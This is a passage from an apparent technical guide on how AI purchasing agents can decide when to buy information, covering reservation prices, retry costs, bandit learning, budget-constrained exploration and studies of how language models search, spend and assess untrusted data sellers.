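The reservation-price method did best or tied for best in every test, though with over 100 models it barely improved on never paying. The simple rule of paying when the free estimates were close did almost as well, but only because Fisch and colleagues let it buy exactly as many estimates as the reservation-price method bought. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how much to buy.

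Pandora also knows the odds for each box, and Ding and colleagues could give their model the exact odds in the three-box puzzle, but an agent buying from an unfamiliar seller may have to learn them as it buys. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, proved that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways of learning during the search.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the idea to a model that writes several answers to the same prompt and keeps the best. Each answer takes computing, and nobody knows beforehand how good the answers can get. The method deliberately estimates z high from the answers so far, so that it keeps generating while it has little data, and it stops once the best answer beats the estimate. It matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while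 generating 15–35% fewer. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (Belloni, Chen and Wei, 2026) instead presents a method that learns reservation prices over a long series of requests, which suits an agent that does similar tasks repeatedly.

Weitzman's third assumption is that Pandora must open a box before she can take its prize, but a company can sign with a supplier it has never checked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that the option to take a box unopened can reverse the best order of search. In her example, a student has places at two schools, and visiting either costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal odds. Under Weitzman's rule, the student visits A first, because its reservation price is 4 and B's is 2.5.

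If the student can accept a place unseen, visiting B first is better. If B is worth nothing, the student accepts A without paying for a visit, since even the worst version of A is better. If B is worth 3, the student visits A as well, in case it is worth 5. With a third school, the best order can depend on what the student learns from the first visit, so the student can't rank the schools once and follow the ranking.

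Doval gives each option a backup value, b, as well as a reservation price. The searcher is indifferent between inspecting the option and taking it unseen when the best alternative is worth b. The backup value solves c = E[max(b − X, 0)], and for school A it is 2. A student with only one other choice should accept A without a visit if that choice is worth less than 2, pay for a visit if it is worth between 2 and 4, and ignore A if it is worth more than 4.

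Those cut-offs determine the best choice when one unchecked option is left. With many options, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But an agent can decide in advance which options it will check and which it will only take without checking. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the best plan of this kind always achieves at least 80% of the value of the best possible plan.

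Information also comes in stages, such as a short summary followed by a full report. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of the problem in which the searcher pays for each stage separately and can give up after any of them. If the searcher must finish every stage before using an option, a form of Weitzman's rule is still optimal, with a new reservation price at each stage. All of these results assume that the searcher wants the same thing as whoever pays. The literature on delegated search does not make that assumption.

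### The cost of retries

Paid calls often fail. A search may return nothing relevant, or a database may reject the way the agent phrased its query. If a $2 call succeeds a quarter of the time and the agent repeats it until it works, the agent needs four calls on average and spends $8. The average cost is the price divided by the chance of success, which is the c/p in the formula for z. An agent with nothing in hand should therefore start only if the answer is worth more than $8.

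The actual cost can be much higher than the average. In this example, the agent has a 32% chance of having nothing after spending $8 and a 10% chance after spending $16.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays the same, but a failure often suggests that the source doesn't have the answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the database has the answer, and that if it does, each call has a 50% chance of finding it. The first call then has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the fourth has less than a 6% chance. If the answer is worth $30, that fourth call is worth about $1.67 and costs $2, so the agent should stop.

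Liu and colleagues built this estimate of retry costs into INTENT, a system that checks an agent's plan before each paid call:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A separate model, trained on records of earlier tool use, simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked.
3. For each call in the plan, INTENT estimates the chance that it will give the agent what it wants, and divides the price by that chance.
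4. INTENT adds up the results and multiplies the total by a caution setting, γ. If the total fits the remaining budget, and the agent can afford the proposed call, the call goes ahead.
5. Otherwise INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan, with the estimated chances, so that it can plan again.

Suppose the plan contains a $2 call with a 25% chance of success and a $6 call with a 75% chance. The listed prices add up to $8, but dividing each price by its chance of success gives an estimate of $16. With γ set to 1 and $12 left, INTENT would block the plan, although an agent that used only the listed prices would treat it as affordable.

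Liu and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a set of problems that require several tool calls. They gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 units and each task a budget of 50. An agent that went over budget failed the task, however good its answer was.

| Model and method | Tasks solved | Tasks within budget | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no prices shown | 19.1% | 34.5% | 102.1 |
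| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 67.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, no prices shown | 18.1% | 24.7% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and spending shown | 48.5% | 87.6% | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 nano with INTENT | 76.0% | 100% | 29.2 |

Without help, the models either exceeded their budgets or became too cautious. GPT-4.1 mini overspent on a third of the tasks even when it could see the prices and its running total, often because it repeated calls that didn't work. GPT-5 nano, which reasons at length before acting, stayed within the budget more often but solved only 59% of the tasks solvable within it, which Liu and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. With INTENT, it solved 93% of those tasks.

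Most of the improvement came from looking ahead at all. A simpler version, which simulated one random continuation of the plan and ignored retry costs, solved 58.9% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 71.4% with GPT-5 nano. The full method added about five percentage points. It also used about three times as many tokens as showing the model its prices and spending, so it makes sense only when the calls cost much more than the computing. Both models are small and now old, and the prices were artificial, so newer agents in real markets may behave differently.

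INTENT checks whether the agent can afford its plan, but not whether the plan is worth the money. In the test, a solved task earned the same score whether the agent had spent 5 units or 50. An agent with INTENT could therefore stay within its budget and still spend more than the plan was worth.

### Teaching an agent when to stop

Another approach is to compare the next purchase with answering now. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a controller that does this before every step. The agent can search, break the question into smaller ones, or answer. The controller scores each option by the progress it is likely to bring, subtracts a penalty that depends on the remaining budget, and divides by the cost. The agent then takes the highest-scoring step, subject to rules that stop it from answering too early.

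Fang and colleagues tested the controller on questions that require several linked facts, with limits of one to three tool calls and 100 to 500 tokens of output. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. With Qwen3-32B, the controller scored highest in 7 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and tied for highest in two more. It helped most when budgets were small. Results with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, were mixed.

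The budget penalty was the most important part. Removing it at the second-largest budget lowered the average F1 from 0.52 to 0.38. A larger budget did not always help. On one set of questions, F1 was 0.60 with two tool calls and 300 tokens but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Fang and colleagues suggest that extra budget can lead to redundant searching.

They call the score "value of information", but it is looser than the calculation in the previous section because it uses fixed weights to estimate progress towards an answer, without measuring how the principal's decision would change. Dividing by cost can also give the wrong order. In the archive example, B returns an average of $6 per dollar spent and A returns $3, but the agent should search A first if it can afford both. Value per dollar is a better guide when the agent can't afford every worthwhile purchase.

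Any such controller also needs a way to judge progress, and models tend to overrate how close they are to an answer. The controller builds on a search method from *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which deals with this by asking the model to score how much its latest step added. If a step adds nothing, the agent tries a different line of search. It answers once the total of these scores passes a threshold. The threshold is the same whatever the stakes, so the method has the same weakness that Dong and colleagues found in confidence thresholds.

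A developer can also train the model to recognise when it has enough information. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, did this with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. They looked for points where one question and its answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled these as places to stop. For each one they made a second conversation that differed only in the last exchange, where a less useful question left the chance below 30%, and labelled it as a place to continue. The model therefore has to learn from what the patient said. The training examples also included a written reason for stopping or continuing.

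Before training, Qwen2.5-3B rarely stopped asking questions, however much information it had about the patient. Ordinary training on examples of good stopping points made it stop when conversations got long. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, both versions did worse than asking a fixed number of questions. The version trained on pairs did better than asking a fixed number, but by less than on familiar cases.

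These labels depend only on the accuracy of the diagnosis, so the model learns nothing about price and would treat a $0.01 question and a $100 test the same way. An agent that spends money could use a model like this to judge whether more information would help, but it would still have to compare the benefit with the full cost.

### A stopping checklist

An agent can combine these methods by following these steps before each purchase. For items that cost a fraction of a cent, it should go through them once for a whole class of purchases.

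1. **Decide what you would do now.** Write down the best action or answer on present evidence, and which findings would change it. If no source on offer could produce such a finding, stop.
2. **Remove what you can't use.** Cross out sources that the mandate forbids and information you already have. Keep a source that is useless alone if it makes another one usable, and value the two together.
3. **Update the odds.** Estimate each source's chance of helping, given everything you have bought so far. Lower the estimate after a failed call, and for sources that resemble the one that failed.
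4. **Work out the full cost.** Include computing, delay and attention. If you would retry a call until it worked, divide its cost per attempt by its chance of success.
5. **Compare buying with stopping.** If you need only the best of several finds, calculate each z and stop if what you have is worth more than all of them. If you will combine the evidence, stop if no purchase, or set of purchases that depend on each other, is worth more than its full cost.
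6. **Consider choosing unseen.** If you can take an option without checking it, and your best alternative is worth less than its backup value, take it and stop.
7. **Check that you can finish.** Add up the rest of the plan, including likely retries. If it doesn't fit the remaining budget, look for a cheaper plan. If there isn't one, stop and tell the principal what is missing.
8. **Buy one item, then start again.** Choose the highest z, or the highest value after costs if you are combining evidence. If the budget can't cover everything worth buying, compare the sets of purchases you can afford and start with the best set.

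## Learning over many tasks which sources are worth paying for

Every method so far needs an estimate of how good each source is, but an agent has little basis for estimating the quality of a new seller. If it does similar work for months, it can learn from its own purchases, but only about the sellers it buys from. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull reveals a single payout from the machine played.

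For a buying agent, each machine is a seller, each pull is a purchase, and the payout is the value of the information minus its full cost. Exploitation means buying from the seller with the best record so far. Exploration means buying from a less familiar seller to find out whether it is better. Regret is what the agent loses by not knowing the best seller from the start. If the best seller would have brought the principal $5,000 over 1,000 tasks and the agent's choices brought $4,700, the regret is $300. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the usual aim as vanishing regret, meaning that the average regret per task shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

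An agent that only exploits can fail badly, because one unlucky first purchase may put it off the best seller for good. A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. It scales payoffs to between 0 and 1, gives each seller the score

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

and buys from the seller with the highest score. Here t is the number of purchases so far and n is the number from that seller. Suppose that after 100 purchases, seller A has given a useful answer in 60% of 90 purchases and seller B in 50% of 10. A scores 0.92 and B scores 1.46, so the agent tries B again. B's bonus shrinks with each purchase, and the agent returns to A if B's record stays worse.

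Which seller is best can also depend on the question. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, sent 200 questions to three web-search providers, Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Tavily won most often, but each of the others won on many questions. Picking the best provider for every question would have cut costs by 37.5% and raised answer quality by 11.8% compared with the best single provider. A contextual bandit is meant to capture this gain by learning how each seller's payoff varies with features of the question. Chu and colleagues' bandit gained much less than the ideal. When providers slowed down in random bursts, it scored 0.591 on answer quality, against 0.572 for always using one fixed provider.

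### When a losing purchase pays off later

Suppose a trial of a new data source costs $50 and has a 20% chance of showing that the source would save the principal $2 on every later task. The trial is then worth an average of 0.2 × $2, or $0.40, per later task, so the agent should buy it only if more than 125 tasks will follow. With 500 tasks to come, the trial gains the principal $150 on average after its cost, even though there is an 80% chance that the principal gets nothing for the $50.

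The agent therefore needs a rough estimate of the horizon, the number of similar tasks still to come, though the exact number is often unknown. If it puts off the trial until only 100 tasks are left, the trial loses $10 on average, so the agent should explore early. If each task has a 1% chance of being the last, about 100 remain on average, which is too few for this trial to pay for itself.

The relevant horizon is the principal's, which can be much longer than a single agent's session. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies a chain of agents that learn from one another's results, where each agent controls a fixed number of rounds and optimizes only for those. In every version of the problem, such a chain has some chance of never finding the best option, however many rounds each agent controls. A company that starts a fresh agent for each job could have the same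 trouble even if the agents share their records, because no single job justifies paying to try an unfamiliar source.

### Who has agreed to pay for learning

Spending $50 on a trial that is worth 40 cents to the current task is overspending if the agent's mandate covers only that task, but it can be sensible if the mandate covers the whole series, because later savings then count. The principal can settle this in advance with an exploration budget, a sum that the agent may spend on trials whose benefit comes later. Without one, the principal may reasonably object to a $50 charge on a job that gained nothing from it.

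A trial is harder to justify when one client pays for it and others benefit. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that recommends options to a series of clients. If the system has a strict duty to act in each client's interest, it must always recommend the option that looks best at the time, so it rarely learns anything. The paper proposes a weaker duty, which requires that each client's expected outcome, given what the system knows, be at least as good as with a default option.

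Suppose the default seller turns out to be worth $8 to each client, and two untested sellers are expected to be worth $10 and $5. The system can recommend the $10 seller outright. It can try the $5 seller only as part of a lottery that sends the client to the $10 seller at least 60% of the time, which keeps the client's expected value at $8 or more. Bahar and colleagues accept that even this requirement may be too loose in banking or health care.

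Conservative bandits are another form of protection and suit a single principal. *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (2023) explains that their total reward must never fall below what a baseline strategy would have earned by the same point. An agent could risk $50 on a trial if it had already saved its principal $60 compared with buying from the usual seller, but not if it had saved nothing yet.

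### Spending a fixed budget across many purchases

In a standard bandit problem, the agent can keep buying until the tasks run out. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds limited resources, such as money, computing or a person's time. Each purchase brings a reward and uses up some of each resource. The agent learns how much reward it gets and how much it uses only by buying, and it must stop when any resource runs out. It can also decline to buy, which uses none of these resources, though time still passes.

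A limited budget changes which purchases are worthwhile. Suppose an agent has $70 and can see three offers, each for a different task:

| Offer | Value | Full cost | Gain after cost | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | $30 | $10 | $20 | $3.00 |
| Market report | $90 | $60 | $30 | $1.50 |
| Expert call | $50 | $40 | $10 | $1.25 |

The agent should buy the filings and the market report, which together use the whole $70 budget and are worth $50 more than they cost. Skipping the expert call is not underspending, even though the call is worth $10 more than it costs, because the agent can afford it only by giving up the market report, and that would cut the total gain to $30.

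The shadow price is the extra value that one more dollar of budget would bring, and so the return that a purchase must beat. If the agent could buy offers in parts, an extra dollar would buy one-fortieth of the expert call, worth $1.25. The filings and the report return more than that per dollar, and the call returns exactly that. In practice the agent has to buy the whole call, so extra money wouldn't help until it reached $40. Shadow prices therefore work best when each purchase is small compared with the budget.

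With a shadow price of λ, the agent should buy information when V > λC rather than when V > C. If the budget is large enough for everything worthwhile, λ is 1, because an unspent dollar is still worth a dollar to the principal. Badanidiyuru and colleagues' model assigns no value to unspent money, so an agent that used it without subtracting costs from rewards would pay $1 for something worth 50 cents near the end of a generous budget. Defining each reward as value minus full cost avoids this.

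An agent doesn't know tomorrow's offers, so it has to learn the shadow price as it goes. One of the algorithms in *Bandits with Knapsacks* gives each resource its own price and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate each seller's reward and resource use from past purchases, leaning towards the favourable end of the plausible range so that untested sellers get a chance.
2. Buy from the seller with the highest ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost, using the current resource prices.
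3. Raise the prices of the resources that the purchase used most.

Pricing each resource separately lets the agent mix sources. Suppose it has $100 and 100 minutes of an analyst's time. One source charges $1 per answer, and another is free but takes a minute of the analyst's time per answer. If the answers are equally good, using either source alone yields 100 answers, and alternating between them yields 200.

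Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that their algorithm's regret is at most about

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m / B)

ignoring constants and logarithms. OPT is the average total reward of the best strategy that knows all the odds in advance, m is the number of sellers, and B is the smallest budget, measured in purchases of the largest possible size. With four sellers and a budget for 400 such purchases, the second term is 10% of OPT. With a budget for 10,000 it is 2%, and with a budget for 16 it is half. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

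### Paying to find out whether a purchase helped

So far we have assumed that the agent sees every payoff for free. But an agent that buys a credit report sees the rating at once and may never learn whether the report led to a better decision. Finding out can mean paying an expert to review the case or redoing the work without the report.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit problem in which the agent receives every reward but must pay a fee to see it. The best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If checking a reward isn't worth the fee now, it won't be worth it on the next task either, because the agent will know no more than it does now and will have fewer tasks left on which to use what it learns. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) shows that the agent loses nothing by doing all its checking first,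 even when some sellers cost more to check than others.

An agent that values one check at a time stops paying for checks too early. Suppose seller A has helped in 8 of 10 checked cases and seller B in 6 of 10. One more success would raise B's rate only to 7 in 11, so the agent would still prefer A, and a single check appears to be worth nothing. But a longer series of checks could show that B is better. Krueger and colleagues' rule therefore estimates how many checks in a row the second-best seller would need to catch up. The agent keeps paying while those checks would together cost less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now.

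A rough calculation gives the number of checks to buy. After k checks, the agent's error about each seller is around 1/√k, so its mistakes over T tasks cost about T/√k. At a price of c each, the checks cost ck. The total is smallest when k is proportional to (T/c)^(2/3), so an agent with eight times as many tasks should buy about four times as many checks, and if checks become eight times as expensive, it should buy about a quarter as many. The minimum total grows in proportion to c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case.

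An agent can often check its purchases later, because the records remain. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study a system that assigns questions to language models and can check only m of its T results, but can go back to any earlier one. At regular intervals, it checks the past question it would learn most from, usually one unlike those it has already checked. The bound on its regret is proportional to T/√m, so four times as many checks halve the bound. The checks are spaced out because new kinds of question keep arriving. If all the tasks are alike, the agent should check early.

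More checks don't help if the checks are biased. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) separates two problems with comparing AI models from a company's own records, and both apply to data sellers. The first is that a seller may look good because the agent used it for easy questions. Testing sellers on randomly chosen questions corrects that. The second is bias in the judge that scores the answers. If it gives long answers higher scores, it will do so in every test, so buying more tests won't correct the bias.

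Khosravi and Huo also show how to avoid checks that can't affect the choice. They lower the scores of the currently chosen models to the bottom of their plausible ranges, raise the others to the top, and choose again. The company can stop checking if the choice stays the same. Otherwise, only the scores on which the two choices differ are worth checking. With the judging errors they measured in real data, the choice stayed the same in 1 of 210 cases, so companies will often have to act before the evidence is conclusive.

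### How well language models explore

A language model that chooses its own sellers may explore too little. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked models to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The models saw each helper's record before every choice. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB kept testing both and mostly moved towards the better one.

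The task is hard because it takes about 200 results from each helper to tell, with reasonable confidence, one that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. Picking the worse helper means only five fewer correct answers over 50 rounds. The more serious fault is that the models stopped exploring, which would lose far more correct answers if the gap in accuracy were bigger or the series longer. In Choi and colleagues' larger tests, telling the models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than choosing helpers at random.

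Tests on other tasks support the same conclusion. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did worse than simple explore-then-exploit programs on every task and budget, often because they used the budget searching close to the first good result they found. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that increasing the randomness of a model's output changed how its choices looked but not the underlying strategy.

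Newer models don't all make the same mistake. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins. Each measurement could test a new candidate or retest an earlier one. They used both an artificial set of candidates and real data, including measurements of a protein called GB1, and compared the models with a simple program that tries small changes to the best candidate it has found. The best possible score was 8.76.

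| | Repeats, artificial set | Final score | Repeats, GB1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models repeated far too many measurements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose its winner on the artificial set after a single measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the program on GB1. The program had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of repeats afterwards to whatever worked best. That advantage may explain some of the small gaps on the artificial set, but not scores near 1 on GB1.

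The models that repeated measurements too often had trouble generating new candidates to test. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. Giving the models a list of untried candidates made all three repeat less, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the program and the two weakest models. Giving them a summary of past results barely changed how often they repeated. Similarly, a buying agent may benefit more from a list of untried sellers than from a better record of the sellers it has already used.

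A developer can also have ordinary software choose the seller. The model judges how useful each result was, and the software keeps the counts and applies a rule such as UCB. Chu and colleagues built a router that works this way, with a small language model as the judge.

### Deciding when to invest

Some purchases are more like investments than trials. A database subscription costs a fixed amount now and makes each later search cheaper, so it pays off only if the same kind of question keeps coming up. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this kind of decision with tools agents build for themselves. A model saw 60 problems of eight types, one after another, and could build three tools. Each tool earned a point for the current problem and for every later one of the same type. Three types made up 85% of the problems on average, but the model didn't know which.

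Wang and Xu presented the same sequences in four ways. In the first, abstract version, the problems were coloured balls and the model could keep or pass on each colour. The second used real mathematics problems with the same choice. In the third, the model also had to write code to claim a type, although the code's quality didn't affect the score. In the fourth, it had to build and run working tools. A good strategy on these sequences is to wait until a type appears a second time before committing to it. The table shows how often each model committed the first time it saw a type.

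| Model | Coloured balls | Mathematics, no code | Code required | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models waited in the abstract version, but almost none did when they had to build something. Opus wrote that it was too early to commit when the task used balls, but when it had tools it started on a script for the first problem it saw. The GPT models' reasoning was turned off in every version, so that can't explain the change.

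Committing early is less of a mistake than these figures suggest. Wang and Xu made sure that a rare type appeared among the first three problems, which puts early commitment at a disadvantage. On their sequences, waiting for a type to appear a second time earns 43.0 points, and building at once earns 34.6. If the types could have any frequencies, the two strategies would earn 37.0 and 36.7, so a model that knew nothing about the design would have had little reason to wait.

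A further test with Haiku is more relevant to spending because it charged points for each tool. At 10 points per tool, the best possible result was 19.7 points, and Haiku earned 10.1 with balls and 2.9 when it had to write code. At 24 points per tool, almost nothing was worth building and the best possible result was 0.1. Haiku lost 33.4 points with balls and 38.5 with code. It had become slower to commit but still spent far too much. Its skill at choosing what to build in the abstract task, when building was free, didn't extend to recognising when to build nothing.

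Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide whether to invest and another do the building, though they haven't tested this. The benefits of training may not carry over to other tasks. Wang and Xu trained a Qwen model on the ball game until its first-sight commitments fell from 74% to 6%, but the improvement disappeared when mathematics problems replaced the balls. A principal also can't assume that a more capable model will budget better. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how well agents did their tasks and how well they predicted their spending.

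### Where the guarantees stop

Bandit guarantees depend on conditions that often don't hold in information markets. *Bandits with Knapsacks* assumes that each seller's quality and cost vary around fixed averages. If prices drift or a database goes stale, old results become misleading. The agent can give recent results more weight, as Chu and colleagues do for delays, but then it must keep trying the sellers it isn't using, because its knowledge of them goes out of date. The advice to stop paying for checks also fails, since an agent that has stopped checking won't notice when a good source gets worse.

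The guarantees are also of little use for short series. With four sellers and money for 16 purchases, a bound of half the best possible reward gives almost no assurance. An agent in that position does better to estimate the value of each trial directly, as in the $50 example, or to use reservation prices if it needs only one good find.

Sellers who react to the buyer are a harder problem. A seller that knows it is on trial can offer its best data at a low price, then raise the price once the agent has committed. If the $50 trial finds a source that saves $2 a task, and the seller then raises its price by $1.50 a task, the trial needs more than 500 later tasks to pay for itself instead of 125. Badanidiyuru and colleagues thought vanishing regret looked hopeless if an opponent could choose the rewards and costs. An agent can protect itself a little by continuing to check at random after the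 trial and keeping a second seller in use. It should count the cost of both when deciding whether to buy the trial.

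## Dealing with sellers when the information cannot be seen first

Besides raising its price, a seller can take advantage of an agent by delivering worse information than it promised, because the agent usually pays before it can read what it is buying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

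Arrow suggested that buyers might rely on the average past value of that kind of information. Suppose half the market reports are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If a good report costs $60 to produce, the sellers of good reports leave, and soon only worthless reports remain. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to datasets, whose accuracy a buyer can't verify from the file alone.

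An agent can value a credit report without seeing the rating, but it has to know how accurate the agency is. The $2,900 value of the report on the new supplier relied on known error rates. If there is a 50% chance that the agency investigates nobody and tosses a coin for each rating, the report is worth only $825. If that chance is above about 58%, the report is worth less than its $500 cost.

### Samples, descriptions and ratings

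*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) separates features that a buyer's agent can check by asking before it pays from quality that emerges only after the transaction. An agent can ask whether a dataset covers the second quarter, but the answer won't show whether the figures are right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a seller's written datasheet signals nothing about quality if good and bad sellers can write it at the same cost, so it helps only when someone penalises false statements.

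A sample gives better evidence. In the market that *Paying to Know* proposes, an agent unlocks product information in steps and can stop after a disappointing start. But the seller chooses what to expose, and the paper doesn't solve the problem of sellers withholding unfavourable evidence. A sample is more reliable if the agent picks the records at random and can check them elsewhere. If 10% of a dataset's records are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one error. An agent can't sample a single fact, such as one share price.

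An agent can consult other buyers' ratings at little cost, but those ratings may also be cheap to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a public system that records ratings of AI agents on blockchains. By May 2026, the system had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. It stops owners from rating their own agents, but one person can control many addresses, so an owner could get around the rule by rating from a different address.

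| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues also found that few ratings came with proof of a real transaction, that reviewers used different scales, and that one extreme rating could shift an agent's overall score. A buying agent should therefore give its own purchase history much more weight than ratings. Even honest ratings reflect the opinions of past customers, who may have had no way to check whether the data was accurate.

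### Refunds, escrow and payment by results

Basic x402 payments can't be reversed, but developers have built extensions that add escrow. The buyer's money goes into a program on a blockchain, and an operator releases it to the seller after delivery. If the operator doesn't act before a deadline, the buyer can take the money back.

Someone still has to decide whether the seller delivered. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) presents the design of a system that its authors' company is building, and acknowledges that the buyer must trust the operator on this. The operator's signed receipt shows that the seller's system reported a delivery, but doesn't prove that one took place.

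*SoK* (2026), a study of payment systems for agents, tested payment in advance and escrow. With payment in advance, a buyer could be charged and receive no service, and retrying didn't help. In one escrow test, where a designated address controlled approval, the system paid for all 12 submissions that broke the specification and only 8 of the 16 that met it. In another test with the same kind of approval, the system paid for 64 results based on altered evidence, but an automatic check of the work rejected all of them. Automatic checks suit tasks with an objective test, such as a calculation that software can repeat, but they can't establish whether the claims in a market report are true.

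Refunds also work less well for information than for physical goods. A buyer can read a report, claim it was useless, and get a refund while keeping what it learned. Sellers who expect this will refuse refunds or raise their prices.

If the truth eventually comes out, the agent can pay according to accuracy. Suppose a forecaster states a probability p that a supplier will deliver on time, and the agent later pays

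$10 × (1 − (x − p)²)

where x is 1 if the supplier was on time and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn $7.90 by saying so and $7.50 by claiming 90%, so exaggeration doesn't pay. But a forecaster who knows nothing can say 50% and also collect $7.50. The agent should therefore pay only for improvement on the forecast it already had, which means that a forecaster who makes it worse owes money.

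*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) designs auctions for cases where sellers know the quality of their data but the buyer can test it only after delivery. Sellers do about as well as they can by describing their data almost honestly. Errors in the buyer's tests leave some distortion, which disappears as the samples grow. These auctions suit large datasets better than a single filing that costs $0.001, because any test would cost more than the filing. The seller also has to wait to be paid, and for many questions the true answer never becomes known.

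### A buyer that can forget

The LessWrong post *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* describes the underlying problem as an inability to commit reliably to forgetting. People can't unread a report, but software can delete text from a language model's working memory. Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues (2024), in *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*, used this idea to build a simulated market called the Information Bazaar:

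1. A buyer agent posts a question and the most it can spend.
2. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with priced passages, including the full text.
3. The buyer's software removes duplicates and picks the three most relevant passages. A language model reads them, compares the prices and decides which to buy.
4. The buyer pays for those passages, and the system erases the rest from its memory.
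5. The buyer can post follow-up questions, and then answers using only what it bought.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since superseded. The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. For each question, the researchers knew one passage that answered it.

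The models chose better when they could read passages before buying them. Llama 2 and GPT-4 bought only the right passage about 18% and 17% more often than when they saw just the titles, and GPT-3.5 about 5% more often. In the full market, Llama 2 gave better answers for the same spending when it could inspect passages. Without inspection, its answers stopped improving after about $50 of simulated money. GPT-4 judged these answers, and it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

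The models' purchases were otherwise erratic. When Rahaman and colleagues offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. It stopped doing so when the researchers had it write a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who objected to overspending. When one version cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 sometimes chose it. Llama 2 also avoided very cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality. The order of the options affected every model's choices.

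These experiments tested whether a model could recognise relevant text. The sellers offered real excerpts at fixed prices, so the buyers never had to detect a false claim or a dishonest quote.

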